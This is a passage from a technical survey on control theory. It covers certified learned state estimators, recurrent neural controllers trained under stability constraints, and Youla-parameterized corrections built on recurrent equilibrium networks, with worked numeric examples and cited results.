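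For nonlinear plants, they train a second network as a Lyapunov function $V(e)$ and pass it to a solver that either proves the required inequalities over a region or returns a counterexample for further training. For a damped pendulum, the solver confirmed

$$V(e_{t+1}) - V(e_t) \le -0.01\,|e_t| + 100\,|x_t|$$

This certificate is weak. It forces $V$ to fall only when the error is more than 10,000 times as large as the state, so it limits the error very little while the pendulum is still swinging. Another example, the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, returns to rest only from some initial states, so the theorem applies to it only locally.

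The accuracy results are more encouraging. Kaur (2025), in *State estimation using machine learning*, reports these root-mean-square errors:

| Plant | Kalman filter (extended if nonlinear) | Unscented filter | Jordan network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass and spring (linear) | 0.513 | – | 0.527 |
| Damped pendulum | 0.159 | 0.169 | 0.130 |
| Reversed Van der Pol oscillator | 0.115 | 0.116 | 0.110 |

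The extended filter was a weak baseline because Kaur linearised the plant only at the origin instead of around each new estimate. The network beat the unscented filter, which doesn't linearise, by 23% on the pendulum and 5% on the oscillator. The tests used 20 runs of each nonlinear plant, and every plant had only two states.

*Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that certifies much larger networks. The method keeps a linear model of the plant and treats everything else, including nonlinear dynamics and external forces, as one unknown disturbance. Its observer (state estimator) estimates both the state and this disturbance. A network computes the corrections from the difference between actual and predicted readings, divided by a small number $\epsilon$.

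Its certificate is a *linear matrix inequality*, a condition that a matrix built from the network's weights has only negative eigenvalues. It relies on the slope of the network's activation function always lying between zero and one. If the inequality holds, a quadratic Lyapunov function decreases fast enough for every estimation error, so the check needs no sampling. Standard solvers handled 9 neurons but not 128, so Wang and colleagues train in two stages. The first penalises sampled errors at which the Lyapunov function doesn't decrease fast enough. The second adjusts the weights until the matrix's largest eigenvalue is negative. For a 576-neuron observer of the X-29 aircraft, training in both stages took 895 seconds, compared with 2,210 using only the second, and gave a smaller estimation error.

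The certificate assumes that the linear model is correct and that the disturbance changes at a bounded rate. While the disturbance keeps changing, the error settles into a band around zero, and the band narrows as $\epsilon$ shrinks. But the equations contain no sensor noise, so the proof offers no substitute for the Kalman filter's minimum variance or its error covariance. With the $\epsilon$ of 0.01 used in the experiments, any noise would enter the network amplified a hundredfold.

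In simulated landings, a quadrotor with this observer had a tracking error of 0.15 metres, compared with 2.20 for the basic controller. That controller's integral gains were zero, so it couldn't remove a steady offset. In a fairer test on a simulated underwater vehicle, the error was 0.050 metres, compared with 0.096 for a conventional disturbance observer. When Wang and colleagues changed the X-29's $A$ and $C$ matrices at random by half their size, producing plants that the certificate didn't cover, only 56 of 100 runs stayed within bounds, compared with 49 for a linear observer.

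### Joining a learned estimator to a controller

These proofs cover only the estimation error, but a safety case must show that the whole loop is stable. For a linear plant with an exact model in the filter, the separation principle guarantees this if the estimation error is stable and the controller would stabilize the plant given the true state. The principle fails for learned estimators in two ways.

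First, the state can affect the estimation error even when the plant is exactly as designed. Suppose a learned linear estimator for the example plant gives too little weight to each reading, by an amount $b$. With the usual feedback gain of 0.794 and no noise, the loop follows

$$x_{t+1} = 0.406\,x_t + 0.794\,e_t, \qquad e_{t+1} = 0.406\,e_t + b\,x_t$$

The controller is stable with exact state measurements, and the estimator is input-to-state stable for every $b$ because its own error shrinks by 59% per step. But the loop is unstable if $b$ exceeds 0.444. Kaur and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because they assume that the system has already been stabilised if necessary. If the stabilising controller uses the estimate, the estimation error also drives the state, and the theorem no longer applies.

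The second failure requires a nonlinearity but no modelling error. Limit the example plant's command to between −1 and 1. The controller can then recover only from states smaller than 5, since beyond that point the plant's growth exceeds the largest command. Start at a state of 4 with an estimate of −4, and use an estimator gain of 0.7, which halves the error at every step:

| Step | Error | Estimate | Command | State | State if measured exactly |
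|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | −4 | +1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.80 | −1 | 5.80 | 3.80 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.96 | −1 | 5.96 | 3.56 |
| 3 | 1 | 5.15 | −1 | 6.15 | 3.27 |

The first command pushes the state the wrong way, past the recoverable limit. The estimator then converges to a state that grows without bound. A faster estimator would not help, because the state passes that limit before the first correction takes effect.

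When the estimator contains an exact plant model, the state doesn't affect the estimation error. The extra condition is then that the controlled plant must be input-to-state stable with respect to that error, which means that a bounded error causes only a bounded deviation and that the deviation vanishes if the error does. The saturated plant satisfies this only locally. The loop recovers if the state starts within 4 of the target and the error is at most 2.9.

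When the state also affects the error, as in a Jordan network, the loop needs a *small-gain condition* as well. Let $\gamma_x$ limit the deviation that a given error can cause, and $\gamma_e$ the error that a given deviation can cause. The loop is stable if

$$\gamma_x(\gamma_e(s)) < s \quad\text{for every } s > 0$$

so that a disturbance shrinks each time it passes around the loop. In the linear example, $\gamma_x$ is multiplication by 1.34 and $\gamma_e$ multiplication by $|b|/0.594$, which again gives a limit of 0.444 on $|b|$. The pendulum certificate is far too loose for this test, since it allows errors thousands of times larger than the state.

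Wang and colleagues' observer has the same dependence, though less obviously. Its disturbance includes the plant's nonlinear terms, so how fast the disturbance changes depends on how fast the state changes, and therefore on the controller that uses the estimate. The observer's certificate doesn't establish that this rate stays within the assumed bound in closed loop, so the engineer has to prove it separately.

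A stable loop can also fail the small-gain condition. With $b = -0.8$, the linear example fails it, even though both of its eigenvalues have absolute value 0.89. A joint Lyapunov function for the state and the estimation error would prove this loop stable.

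## Training a whole recurrent controller under stability constraints

A joint Lyapunov function is also the main tool when one network replaces both the filter and the feedback law. Such a network need not contain a state estimate, so there may be no estimation error to bound. The loop is stable if some energy-like function of both the plant state and the network's memory falls at every step. Gu and colleagues train recurrent controllers with a method that guarantees such a function exists after every weight update.

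### From a network to a matrix inequality

They write the network as a linear system connected to its activation functions:

$$\xi_{t+1} = A_K\xi_t + B_1q_t + B_2y_t, \qquad u_t = C_1\xi_t + D_1q_t + D_2y_t$$

$$r_t = C_2\xi_t + D_3y_t, \qquad q_t = \phi(r_t)$$

Here $\xi_t$ is the memory, and $\phi$ applies a fixed function such as tanh to each entry of $r_t$. Only the last equation is nonlinear, and the proof replaces it with an inequality. For tanh, $q = \tanh(r)$ always lies between 0 and $r$. If we write $q = (r+z)/2$, this becomes $|z| \le |r|$, or $r^2 - z^2 \ge 0$.

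With a linear plant and no noise, the plant state and memory $\zeta = (x,\xi)$ follow $\zeta_{t+1} = \mathcal A\zeta_t + \mathcal Bz_t$, with $r_t = \mathcal C\zeta_t$. The engineer looks for a positive definite matrix $P$, a rate $\rho$ and positive weights $\lambda_i$ such that $V(\zeta) = \zeta^\top P\zeta$ satisfies

$$V(\zeta_{t+1}) - \rho^2V(\zeta_t) + \sum_i\lambda_i\,(r_i^2 - z_i^2) \le 0$$

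for every $\zeta_t$ and $z_t$. In the real loop the sum is never negative, so $V$ shrinks by at least the factor $\rho^2$ at each step. The left side is quadratic in $\zeta$ and $z$, so the condition is equivalent to a matrix inequality, with the $\lambda_i$ on the diagonal of $\Lambda$:

$$\mathcal F^\top P\,\mathcal F + \mathcal G^\top\Lambda\,\mathcal G \preceq \begin{bmatrix}\rho^2P & 0\\ 0 & \Lambda\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \mathcal F = [\,\mathcal A\;\;\mathcal B\,], \quad \mathcal G = [\,\mathcal C\;\;0\,]$$

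For the example plant and the controller $u = -a\,y - b\tanh(y)$ with positive $b$, this reduces to $1.2 - a \le \rho$ and $a + b - 1.2 \le \rho$. With $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.8$, both hold at $\rho = 0.8$, so every deviation shrinks by at least 20% per step.

### Keeping the weights in the allowed set

When the weights and $P$ are both unknown, the inequality contains products of unknowns, and the set of solutions isn't convex. Gu and colleagues rearrange it so that only $P$ and its inverse $Q$ appear, and replace $P$ with $2\bar P - \bar PQ\bar P$, where $\bar P$ is the solution from the previous training step. When $P$ is a single number, this replaces the curve $1/q$ with its tangent at $q = 1/\bar p$. The tangent never lies above the curve, so any weights that satisfy the new inequality also satisfy the original. Gu and colleagues treat $\Lambda$ the same way, which makes the inequality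 linear in all the unknowns.

Training then alternates between two steps. A policy-gradient step changes the weights to increase the reward, using only measured rewards. A projection step then solves a convex problem to find nearby weights that satisfy the inequality. If the gradient step on the example plant proposes $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.8$ when the required rate is 0.95, the nearest allowed controller has $a = 0.25$ and the same $b$. The previous solution always satisfies the next inequality, so every projection has a solution if the first one does.

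The proof requires the plant's matrices and assumes there is no noise, but it extends to noise of finite variance if $\rho$ is below one. The square root of $V$ is a norm and the slope of tanh never exceeds one, so noise adds at most a constant multiple of its own size to that norm, and the state's mean square stays bounded.

Gu and colleagues also cover plants that are partly unknown or nonlinear. They put the unknown part in a separate block, describe it with another quadratic inequality, and require stability for every block that satisfies it. An engineer can use this to require the stability margin that LQG design lacks, for example against an input gain known only within limits. But the method does not limit the excess cost, because policy gradient may stop at a poor controller within the allowed set.

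### Results and later designs

Gu and colleagues tested the method in simulation on six tasks: a linear and a nonlinear inverted pendulum, a pole on a cart, a two-link arm driven only at its first joint, lane keeping for a car, and frequency control on a 39-bus model of the New England power grid. They compared it with the same training without projection, over three random seeds. The projected controllers reached high rewards within a few projection steps, and their trajectories converged in every task. Without projection, trajectories from some starting states diverged in every task except lane keeping, where the plant is stable without control.

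The comparison favours the projected method because it receives the plant model and starts from a Lyapunov matrix from a classical design procedure. Five of the six plants are linear, so a classical linear controller would have been a more informative baseline. In the two pendulum tasks, Gu and colleagues set $\rho = 1$. At that value the inequality bounds the state but doesn't guarantee that it converges.

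Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers*, let the activations depend on one another within a single time step. The network must solve an equation for $q_t$ at each step, and for activations such as tanh their stability condition also ensures that the equation has exactly one solution. They replace the tangent approximation with a change of variables from H-infinity design. For linear plants, the resulting convex condition admits every controller that the original matrix inequality admits, as long as the memory is the same size as the plant state. The method needs no stabilising controller to start from, unlike some designs that keep an observer. On a nonlinear pendulum, a network with 4 activations achieved slightly higher reward than one of Gu and colleagues' networks with 8.

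A second test used a neural network model of the pendulum's dynamics, learned from data, in the projection. The resulting controller brought the true pendulum upright from all 49 starting points tested. The proof covers only the learned model, so those 49 runs are the only evidence that the controller works on the true pendulum.

*Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) added gain bounds and compared its network with a linear controller trained under the same constraints. On a pendulum with a reward that penalised only control effort, the network's penalty was about a tenth of the linear controller's. Two unconstrained networks had even lower penalties because they learned to output zero, which lets the pendulum fall.

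Their second plant was a flexible rod on a cart. They designed the controller for a rigid rod plus an unknown part large enough to include the flexing, and required the gain from a disturbing force to the state to stay below a bound of just under one. The network again earned much more reward than the linear controller. But they designed these controllers in continuous time and ran them in discrete steps, and they note that the guarantee does not cover the discretised loop. A certificate for a digital controller has to use the discrete-time equations, as Gu and colleagues' does.

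### What the constraints cost

The inequality excludes many stable controllers. It lets each activation's output take any value within its bounds, independently of the others. On the example plant, consider

$$u = -0.8\,y + \tanh(y) - \tanh(0.9\,y)$$

The two tanh terms nearly cancel, and each step multiplies the deviation by between 0.4 and 0.5. But the bounds also allow the first term to equal $y$ while the second is zero. The multiplier would then be 1.4, so no choice of $P$ and $\Lambda$ can certify this controller. An extra inequality relating the two activations would allow it to be certified, and Gu and colleagues suggest including slope limits so that fewer stable controllers are excluded. On larger plants, restricting $V$ to quadratic functions and using the tangent approximation also exclude some controllers.

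Training computation limits the size of the network. According to Junnarkar and colleagues' 2024 analysis, the work for each projection grows with the sixth power of the number of plant states plus activations, so doubling both multiplies it by 64. Gu and colleagues used 16 memory variables and 16 activations, giving 833 weights with one sensor and one actuator. Even the small quadrotor policy that Eschmann and colleagues flew, which has no such certificate, has 2,084 parameters. The extra computation occurs only in training, so the finished controller runs as fast as any network of its size.

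More activations can make the result worse. In the 2024 pendulum tests, the average cost, as a share of the maximum possible, rose from 0.00 with 8 activations to 0.05 with 16 and 0.27 with 32. Junnarkar and colleagues attribute this increase to unstable training. Projecting less often saves time, but projecting only every 20th iteration raised the cost from 0.02 to 0.23.

### Guarantees that hold only in a region

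The controllers above include direct linear paths from the readings and memory to the command, so a large deviation can produce a large command. Many networks instead limit their output. Suppose the controller for the example plant is $u = -1.6\tanh(x)$, with the state measured exactly and no noise:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t - 1.6\tanh(x_t)$$

Near zero, each step multiplies the deviation by $-0.4$, so the loop settles quickly. For large $x$, the command can't exceed 1.6, while the plant adds $0.2\,x$ per step. The two balance at about $|x| = 8$. The state converges to zero if it starts inside that limit and diverges if it starts beyond it. Trajectories starting at 7.9 and 8.1 look almost the same for the first few steps, because their distance from the limit grows by only 20% per step.

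The global matrix inequality correctly fails for this controller, because the effective gain of tanh can be close to zero. A regional version uses tighter bounds that hold only for $|x| \le r$, where the ratio $\tanh(x)/x$ is at least $\tanh(r)/r$. With $r = 5$, the multipliers lie between $-0.4$ and 0.88, which proves convergence from any starting point with $|x| \le 5$. The proof works for every $r$ up to the true limit of about 8.

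On larger plants, a trajectory may leave the range where the bounds hold before it converges. *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2025) therefore uses sets of the form $x^\top Px \le c$ and looks for the largest one on which the Lyapunov function decreases. A trajectory that starts in such a set can't leave it. The true region of attraction is rarely an ellipsoid, so this estimate usually omits some safe starting states.

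*Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (2024) derives global and regional matrix inequalities for a general class of recurrent networks. *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties* (2025) uses a recurrent network as the plant model and keeps an observer in the controller. Under mild assumptions, its regional condition always has a solution if the region is small enough, so a solution alone is weak evidence of safety. The assessor has to compare the certified region with the states the plant will actually reach.

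A guarantee can also be regional because the plant is nonlinear, even if the commands are unlimited. Gu and colleagues' bound on the pendulum's nonlinearity holds only within 1.4 radians of upright, so their proof covers only trajectories that stay within that range.

### Bounded commands and Gaussian noise

With Gaussian noise, even a regional guarantee fails eventually. If the command stays within $\pm1.6$, the example plant's state after $T$ steps is

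$$x_T = 1.2^T\left(x_0 + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{u_t}{1.2^{t+1}} + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{w_t}{1.2^{t+1}}\right)$$

The commands can contribute at most $1.6/0.2 = 8$ to the bracket, whatever the controller does. The noise contribution is Gaussian, with a variance that approaches $1/0.44 = 2.27$. Starting from $x_0 = 0$, the noise contribution ends up beyond $\pm8$ with a probability of about one in nine million. The bracket then stays away from zero, and the state grows by about 20% per step. Because this probability is positive, the mean square of the state grows without limit under every controller with bounded commands. The probability of divergence is at least as large from every later state, so the loop eventually diverges with probability one.

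The same argument applies to any plant with a strictly unstable mode that Gaussian noise excites. It covers both recurrent networks with bounded outputs and LQG controllers on real hardware, because real actuators have limits. On the example plant, the LQG command has a standard deviation of 1.18, so an actuator limited to $\pm1.6$ would saturate on about 18% of steps. The theorem that gives the LQG loop a finite average cost assumes an actuator without limits, so switching to a bounded network gives up a guarantee that the loop on real hardware never had. With a real actuator, even linear feedback from an exactly measured state may stabilize the plant only within a region of attraction, which *Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems with State-Dependent Representation* (2025) gives a way to estimate.

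If the disturbance is bounded, a permanent guarantee is possible again. With $u = -1.6\tanh(x)$ and $|w|$ at most 1.15, a state that starts within 1.7 of the target always stays within that distance.

### Penalties in place of constraints

Penalising instability during training takes less computation than forbidding it. Junnarkar and colleagues also tried this in 2024, replacing the projection with a penalty on violations of their matrix inequality. A finished controller that satisfies the inequality has the same guarantee as a projected one. On the pendulum, the penalty worked about as well as projection. On the flexible rod, when the penalty was strong enough to give a valid certificate with all three seeds, the controller earned about a quarter of the projected controller's reward. Controllers trained with weaker penalties earned more reward but had no certificate.

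*Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (Xie, Krupa and Bemporad, 2026) uses a penalty in training to replace both an extended Kalman filter and the predictive controller connected to it. At every step, the predictive controller simulates the plant several steps ahead, finds the best sequence of commands within the limits, and applies the first. The plant was a simulated chemical reactor. A sensor measured the reactant's concentration but not the reactor's temperature, and the controller set the temperature of the cooling jacket.

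They trained a recurrent network on 100 runs of the existing loop to produce the same commands from the same readings. A second term in the training loss penalised any failure of a learned quadratic function $V$ to satisfy

$$\tau V_{t+2} + V_{t+1} - (1+\tau)V_t \le -S_t$$

where $S_t$ is positive away from the target. With $\tau = 0$, this is the usual requirement that $V$ fall at every step. With a positive $\tau$, $V$ may rise briefly if it falls enough over two steps. Because training had no access to the true temperature, the Kalman filter's estimates took its place.

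The network took 0.057 milliseconds per command, compared with 193 for the existing loop, making it more than 3,000 times as fast. The comparison used Python code and one particular optimiser, and a faster solver would reduce the gap. In 150,000 new simulated runs, with sensor noise bounded at 0.04 units of concentration, the network never broke the reactor's limits or a version of the condition on $V$ that allows for sensor noise. Xie and colleagues therefore conclude with 99.9999% confidence that the chance of breaking either one in a new run is at most one in 10,000. That conclusion applies only to runs with the same distribution of starting states and noise, on a plant identical to the simulated one.

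One experiment tested what the stability terms add by shortening the predictive controller's horizon from ten steps to one, which made it a poor teacher. All three controllers (the teacher, a network trained only to imitate it, and the network trained with the stability terms) succeeded from 1,208 of 2,000 starting states. Only the network with the stability terms succeeded from another 101, and all three failed from the remaining 691. The stability terms therefore helped in about 5% of cases, but the resulting controller still failed in about 35%.

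Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, instead allow for imitation errors in advance. They choose a maximum command error, tighten the predictive controller's limits so that errors of that size are harmless, and retrain the network until statistical tests indicate that its errors stay within that maximum. An unstable plant needs a large allowance. On the example plant, for instance, command errors of up to 0.1 can move the state by 2.6 within ten steps. The method also assumes that the sensors measure the full state exactly, so there is no filter to replace.

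### Training on recordings or in the loop

Another weakness of imitation is that a small error in the commands can have a large effect once the network's own commands determine its next readings. In the extreme case of Doyle's plant with $q = s = 60$, the loop would be unstable if a network reproduced the LQG commands but made each one 2% too large. The mean squared imitation error would be only 0.04% of the mean squared command.

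Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, studied this difference by training two identical networks of 100 units to bring a moving mass to rest at a target. The networks received the mass's position but not its velocity. One network controlled the mass during training and learned from the resulting distance to the target. The other learned from recorded data to reproduce a trained controller's responses to random inputs. They also periodically tested the second network in the loop.

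The second network's control error spiked partway through training, with no comparable change in its imitation error. The control error later recovered, while the imitation error improved only slightly. Over all of training, the imitation error fell about tenfold and the control error about ten-thousandfold. An engineer who stopped when the imitation error levelled off could have chosen a network that failed in closed-loop control. Xie and colleagues reduced this risk by training eight candidates and choosing the one with the smallest error in closed-loop tests.

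Training in the loop doesn't guarantee stability either. The first network began by pushing the mass back in proportion to its position, which makes the mass oscillate with growing amplitude. The network then made little progress until it learned to infer velocity from past readings, which brought the eigenvalues of the combined plant and network inside the unit circle. The training runs lasted only 50 steps, too short to penalise a slow instability heavily. In Ger and Barak's simplified model, a feedback gain of 0.01 on position makes the oscillation grow by 28% in 50 steps, but about 145-fold in 1,000.

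## Keeping the filter and learning a response to its prediction errors

Another way to guarantee stability is to leave the Kalman filter and feedback law running and train a network to add a correction to their command. If the plant is linear, the model is exact, and the network receives only the filter's prediction errors (innovations), the loop is stable whenever the network is stable. Training then needs no matrix inequality that involves the plant.

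This structure is the *Youla parameterization*, which Dante Youla and Vladimír Kučera developed independently in the 1970s for linear controllers. The learned part is the Youla parameter from the earlier proof about data requirements, but it may now be nonlinear.

### A correction that forms no new loop

Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021), in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, write the controller as

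$$\hat x_{t+1} = A\hat x_t + Bu_t + L\nu_t, \qquad \nu_t = y_t - C\hat x_t$$

$$u_t = -K\hat x_t + \tilde u_t, \qquad \tilde u = \mathcal Q(\nu)$$

Here $\nu_t$ is the innovation, $\tilde u_t$ is the added action, and $\mathcal Q$ is the learned system, which may have memory. The gains $L$ and $K$ can come from LQG design or any other method that makes $A - LC$ and $A - BK$ stable.

Because the filter receives the full command $u_t$, the estimation error follows the same equation as before:

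$$e_{t+1} = (A - LC)e_t + w_t - Lv_t, \qquad \nu_t = Ce_t + v_t$$

$$x_{t+1} = (A - BK)x_t + BKe_t + B\tilde u_t + w_t$$

The added action appears only in the last equation. Noise drives the estimation error, the error and sensor noise produce the innovations, the innovations drive $\mathcal Q$, and $\mathcal Q$ acts on the plant. The plant does not feed back into the innovations, so adding $\mathcal Q$ creates no new feedback loop, only a chain of stable systems. For example, a learned part that multiplies every innovation by 100 would perform terribly but would not destabilise the plant.

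The Kalman filter's own guarantees also survive. On a plant that meets the filter's assumptions, the estimate still has the smallest mean squared error and the computed covariance still matches the actual error covariance, whatever the network outputs.

All of this depends on the filter receiving the network's added action $\tilde u_t$. If the engineer sends that action to the actuator but passes only $-K\hat x_t$ to the filter, the error on the example plant follows $e_{t+1} = 0.406\,e_t + \tilde u_t$ plus noise. A learned part that multiplies innovations by 0.6 then makes the error grow without limit.

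### Which controllers have this form

The theorem by Wang, Barbara and colleagues uses two properties. A system is *contracting* if trajectories from different starting points, given the same inputs, converge exponentially:

$$|x^a_t - x^b_t| \le \beta\alpha^t\,|x^a_0 - x^b_0|, \qquad \alpha < 1$$

It is *Lipschitz* if it has a gain bound on differences, so that changing the input signal by a given amount changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that amount. For a linear plant with an exact model, they prove that:

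- every contracting and Lipschitz $\mathcal Q$ gives a contracting and Lipschitz closed loop
- every controller that gives such a closed loop can be written in this form with a contracting and Lipschitz $\mathcal Q$.

The form therefore covers all of these closed loops and no others. The proof of the second statement connects any controller that achieves such a loop to a simulated copy of the plant, with the innovations as the simulation's sensor noise and $L$ times the innovations as its disturbance. The simulated state then equals the filter's estimate, and adding $K\hat x_t$ to the controller's command gives the $\tilde u_t$ that reproduces the original controller. This $\mathcal Q$ is the original closed loop with particular noises, so it is also contracting and Lipschitz.

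Contraction is stricter than the convergence to an operating point that Gu and colleagues require. Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *React to Surprises*, argue that learned controllers need contraction because they will face conditions that were not in their training data. But some useful controllers don't have it. No controller with bounded commands can make the example plant contracting everywhere, since two states far enough beyond the recoverable limit move apart whatever the actuator does. On an unstable plant with a saturating actuator, the theorem applies only while the commands stay within the actuator's limits.

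### A network that is contracting for every set of weights

The remaining problem is to train $\mathcal Q$ without letting it become unstable. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, designed a network for this purpose. Its memory $\xi_t$ and activations $q_t$ follow

$$\xi_{t+1} = A_\xi\xi_t + B_1q_t + B_2\nu_t + b_1$$

$$q_t = \phi(C_1\xi_t + D_{11}q_t + D_{12}\nu_t + b_2)$$

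and its output is a linear combination of $\xi_t$, $q_t$ and $\nu_t$ plus a constant. Because $q_t$ appears on both sides, the network has to solve for an equilibrium at each step, which gives it its name. If $D_{11}$ has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, the activations can be computed one after another instead. In tests by Revay and colleagues, this simpler version fitted data about as well.

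A recurrent equilibrium network is contracting if a certain matrix $H$, built from its weights and a Lyapunov matrix, is positive definite. The methods in the previous section adjust the weights and then restore a matrix inequality. Revay and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They let training choose an arbitrary matrix $X$, compute

$$H = X^\top X + \epsilon I$$

with a small positive $\epsilon$, and read the weights off the blocks of $H$. This $H$ is positive definite for every $X$, so every $X$ gives a contracting network.

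With one memory variable and no activations, $H$ is a two-by-two matrix and the calculation reduces to

$$A_\xi = \frac{2h_{12}}{h_{11} + h_{22}}$$

In a positive definite matrix, $|h_{12}|$ is less than $\sqrt{h_{11}h_{22}}$, which never exceeds the average of $h_{11}$ and $h_{22}$, so $|A_\xi|$ is always below one. When $\epsilon$ is negligible, an $X$ with rows $(1, 2)$ and $(0, 1)$ gives $A_\xi \approx 0.67$, and one with rows $(-50, 60)$ and $(7, 1)$ gives $A_\xi \approx -0.97$. The second network still forgets, but slowly. An engineer who needs faster forgetting can build a maximum $\alpha$ into the construction. A similar formula can be used to build in a chosen gain bound.

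Ordinary gradient descent can therefore adjust $X$ and the other free parameters with no projection or penalty, and the network is contracting whenever an engineer stops training. With 20 activations, each training epoch took Wang, Barbara and colleagues 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.64 seconds for Gu and colleagues' projection method. With 140 activations, the times were 0.18 and 36.76 seconds.

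Wang, Barbara and colleagues prove that a large enough recurrent equilibrium network can approximate any contracting and Lipschitz system as closely as desired, for innovations up to any chosen size. Innovations above that size may make the approximation poor, but they can't make the network unstable. Solving for the equilibrium is slow in large networks, so Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, replace that step with an ordinary deep network whose gain is at most one. They report training and inference up to ten times faster with similar performance.

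### When the correction can lower the cost

If the base is the optimal LQG controller and its assumptions hold, the best correction is zero. The formula for the average cost shows this directly. Its only controllable term depends on $u_t + K\hat x_t$, which here is $\tilde u_t$. When $\mathcal Q$ uses only innovations from earlier steps, the excess cost is the long-run average of

$$\tilde u_t^\top S\,\tilde u_t$$

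with $S = R + B^\top PB$. On the example plant, $S$ is 2.95, so a correction with a mean square of 0.1 raises the cost from 5.58 to 5.88. The loop remains stable, but the training has only done harm.

A comparison can hide this if the network receives the newest reading before the base controller does. In the equations above, $\tilde u_t$ may depend on $\nu_t$, while $\hat x_t$ uses readings only up to $y_{t-1}$. On the example plant, the best correction is then $-0.525\,\nu_t$, which is linear and only matches the cost of 3.18 that an LQG controller achieves when it uses the current reading.

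The correction is also linear if the base has the right model but was tuned for the wrong cost weights or noise covariances. In that case, solving the Riccati equations again gives the optimum without any training.

A nonlinear correction can help when the noise isn't Gaussian. With a linear plant and quadratic cost, the best one is

$$\tilde u_t = -K\big(E[x_t \mid Y] - \hat x_t\big)$$

where $Y$ is the set of readings available for the command. It replaces the Kalman estimate with the true conditional mean while leaving the filter in place. If a sensor occasionally gives wild readings, for example, the correction can cancel most of the filter's overreaction to them. The stability theorem still applies because it doesn't assume Gaussian noise.

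A learned nonlinear correction can also improve on a linear one when the command is limited. Revay and colleagues designed controllers for a two-state plant that had to keep the command within ±5 while countering step disturbances of up to ±10. A linear correction responds in proportion to the disturbance, so one gentle enough for the largest step leaves an error after small ones. The nonlinear correction quickly drove the output to zero after small disturbances and responded less aggressively to large ones. They fixed the network's internal weights at random and trained only its output weights. The closed-loop response is then linear in the trained weights, apart from a fixed offset, so a convex solver can find the best weights for the training data.

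Wang, Barbara and colleagues tested both kinds of objective on a simulated linear cart and pole, with a base LQG controller designed for random weights and covariances. One task was a standard LQG problem, and the other heavily penalised commands beyond ±2. Across ten seeds, the recurrent equilibrium network fed with innovations reached the lowest final cost on both tasks. An LSTM, a common recurrent network, reached similar costs when fed with innovations, but it needed more training and had no stability guarantee. Every type of network they tried did better with innovations than with raw readings.

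They also trained the networks by random search, which perturbs the weights and compares the resulting costs. Each perturbed controller was stabilising by construction, so they suggest the method could be suitable for training on hardware. That would require a sufficiently accurate plant model.

### Short training runs on Doyle's plant

Barbara, Wang and colleagues chose Doyle's two-state plant as a harder test. Its optimal controller is close to the stability boundary, so training can easily cross it. They started from a detuned LQG controller and trained on 100-second runs, comparing a network fed with innovations to one fed with raw readings. Both were recurrent equilibrium networks, so each was stable on its own.

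The network given innovations converged smoothly to a nearly optimal cost. The network given raw readings never approached that cost and repeatedly produced unstable loops during training. Two of its controllers, saved after 1,500 and 4,000 epochs, appeared to stabilise the plant during the 100-second runs but diverged in longer ones.

Two Riccati equations already give the optimum here, so the experiment tests the training method and does not show that a network is needed. The controller also had an exact model of the plant. Guaranteeing stability by construction does not widen the stability margin, and the optimal loop on this plant has almost no margin.

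### What changes on a nonlinear plant

If the sensors measure the full state exactly, much of the linear result carries over. The innovation is then the last disturbance,

$$\nu_t = x_t - f(x_{t-1}, u_{t-1}) = w_{t-1}$$

and the added action can't influence it. Barbara, Wang and colleagues prove that the form again covers all contracting and Lipschitz closed loops and no others, provided the base controller already gives one.

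Several groups have built on this case under the name *performance boosting*. *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adds limits on states and commands. *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems* (2025) projects the added action onto a permitted set, so a designer can reserve part of the actuator's range for it. *Context-Enriched Performance Boosting via Operator Decomposition* (2026) lets the network use information about its surroundings. It also notes that the form is known to include every stability-preserving controller only when the model is perfect.

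When a nonlinear plant also has hidden states, contraction can fail even with an exact model. Barbara, Wang and colleagues give an example with one state. With the reference signal at zero, the plant and observer are

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5|x_t| + u_t + w_t, \qquad \hat x_{t+1} = 0.5|\hat x_t| + u_t$$

The sensor measures $x_t$ without noise, and the observer ignores the reading except to compute the innovation $\nu_t = x_t - \hat x_t$. The base command is zero, and the learned part has no memory:

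$$\tilde u_t = \min(2.5 - 5\nu_t,\ 0)$$

The plant, the observer and the learned part are each contracting and Lipschitz, but under a constant disturbance of 2, the loop's long-run behaviour depends on where it starts. From $x = 0$ and $\hat x = -1$, the state settles at about $-1.44$. From $x = -1$ and $\hat x = 0$, it eventually cycles through 6.3, $-0.9$ and $-9.3$.

The absolute value causes this. The innovation follows $\nu_{t+1} = 0.5|x_t| - 0.5|\hat x_t| + w_t$. The first two terms equal $0.5\,\nu_t$ when $x$ and $\hat x$ are both positive, and $-0.5\,\nu_t$ when both are negative. Commands change the signs of $x$ and $\hat x$, so they influence the next innovation, which puts the learned part inside a feedback loop. On a linear plant, the first two terms would equal the same multiple of $\nu_t$ whatever the commands.

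The state still can't run away. Whatever the command, $|\nu_{t+1}|$ is at most $0.5|\nu_t| + 2$, so the innovation eventually stays within 4 of zero, which limits the added action and therefore the state. Barbara, Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this for plants with a contracting base loop and a contracting observer that reproduces the plant exactly when there is no noise. Two runs with the same inputs satisfy

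$$|\Delta\chi_t| \le \kappa\,\alpha^t + \gamma_1\max_{s<t}|d_s|$$

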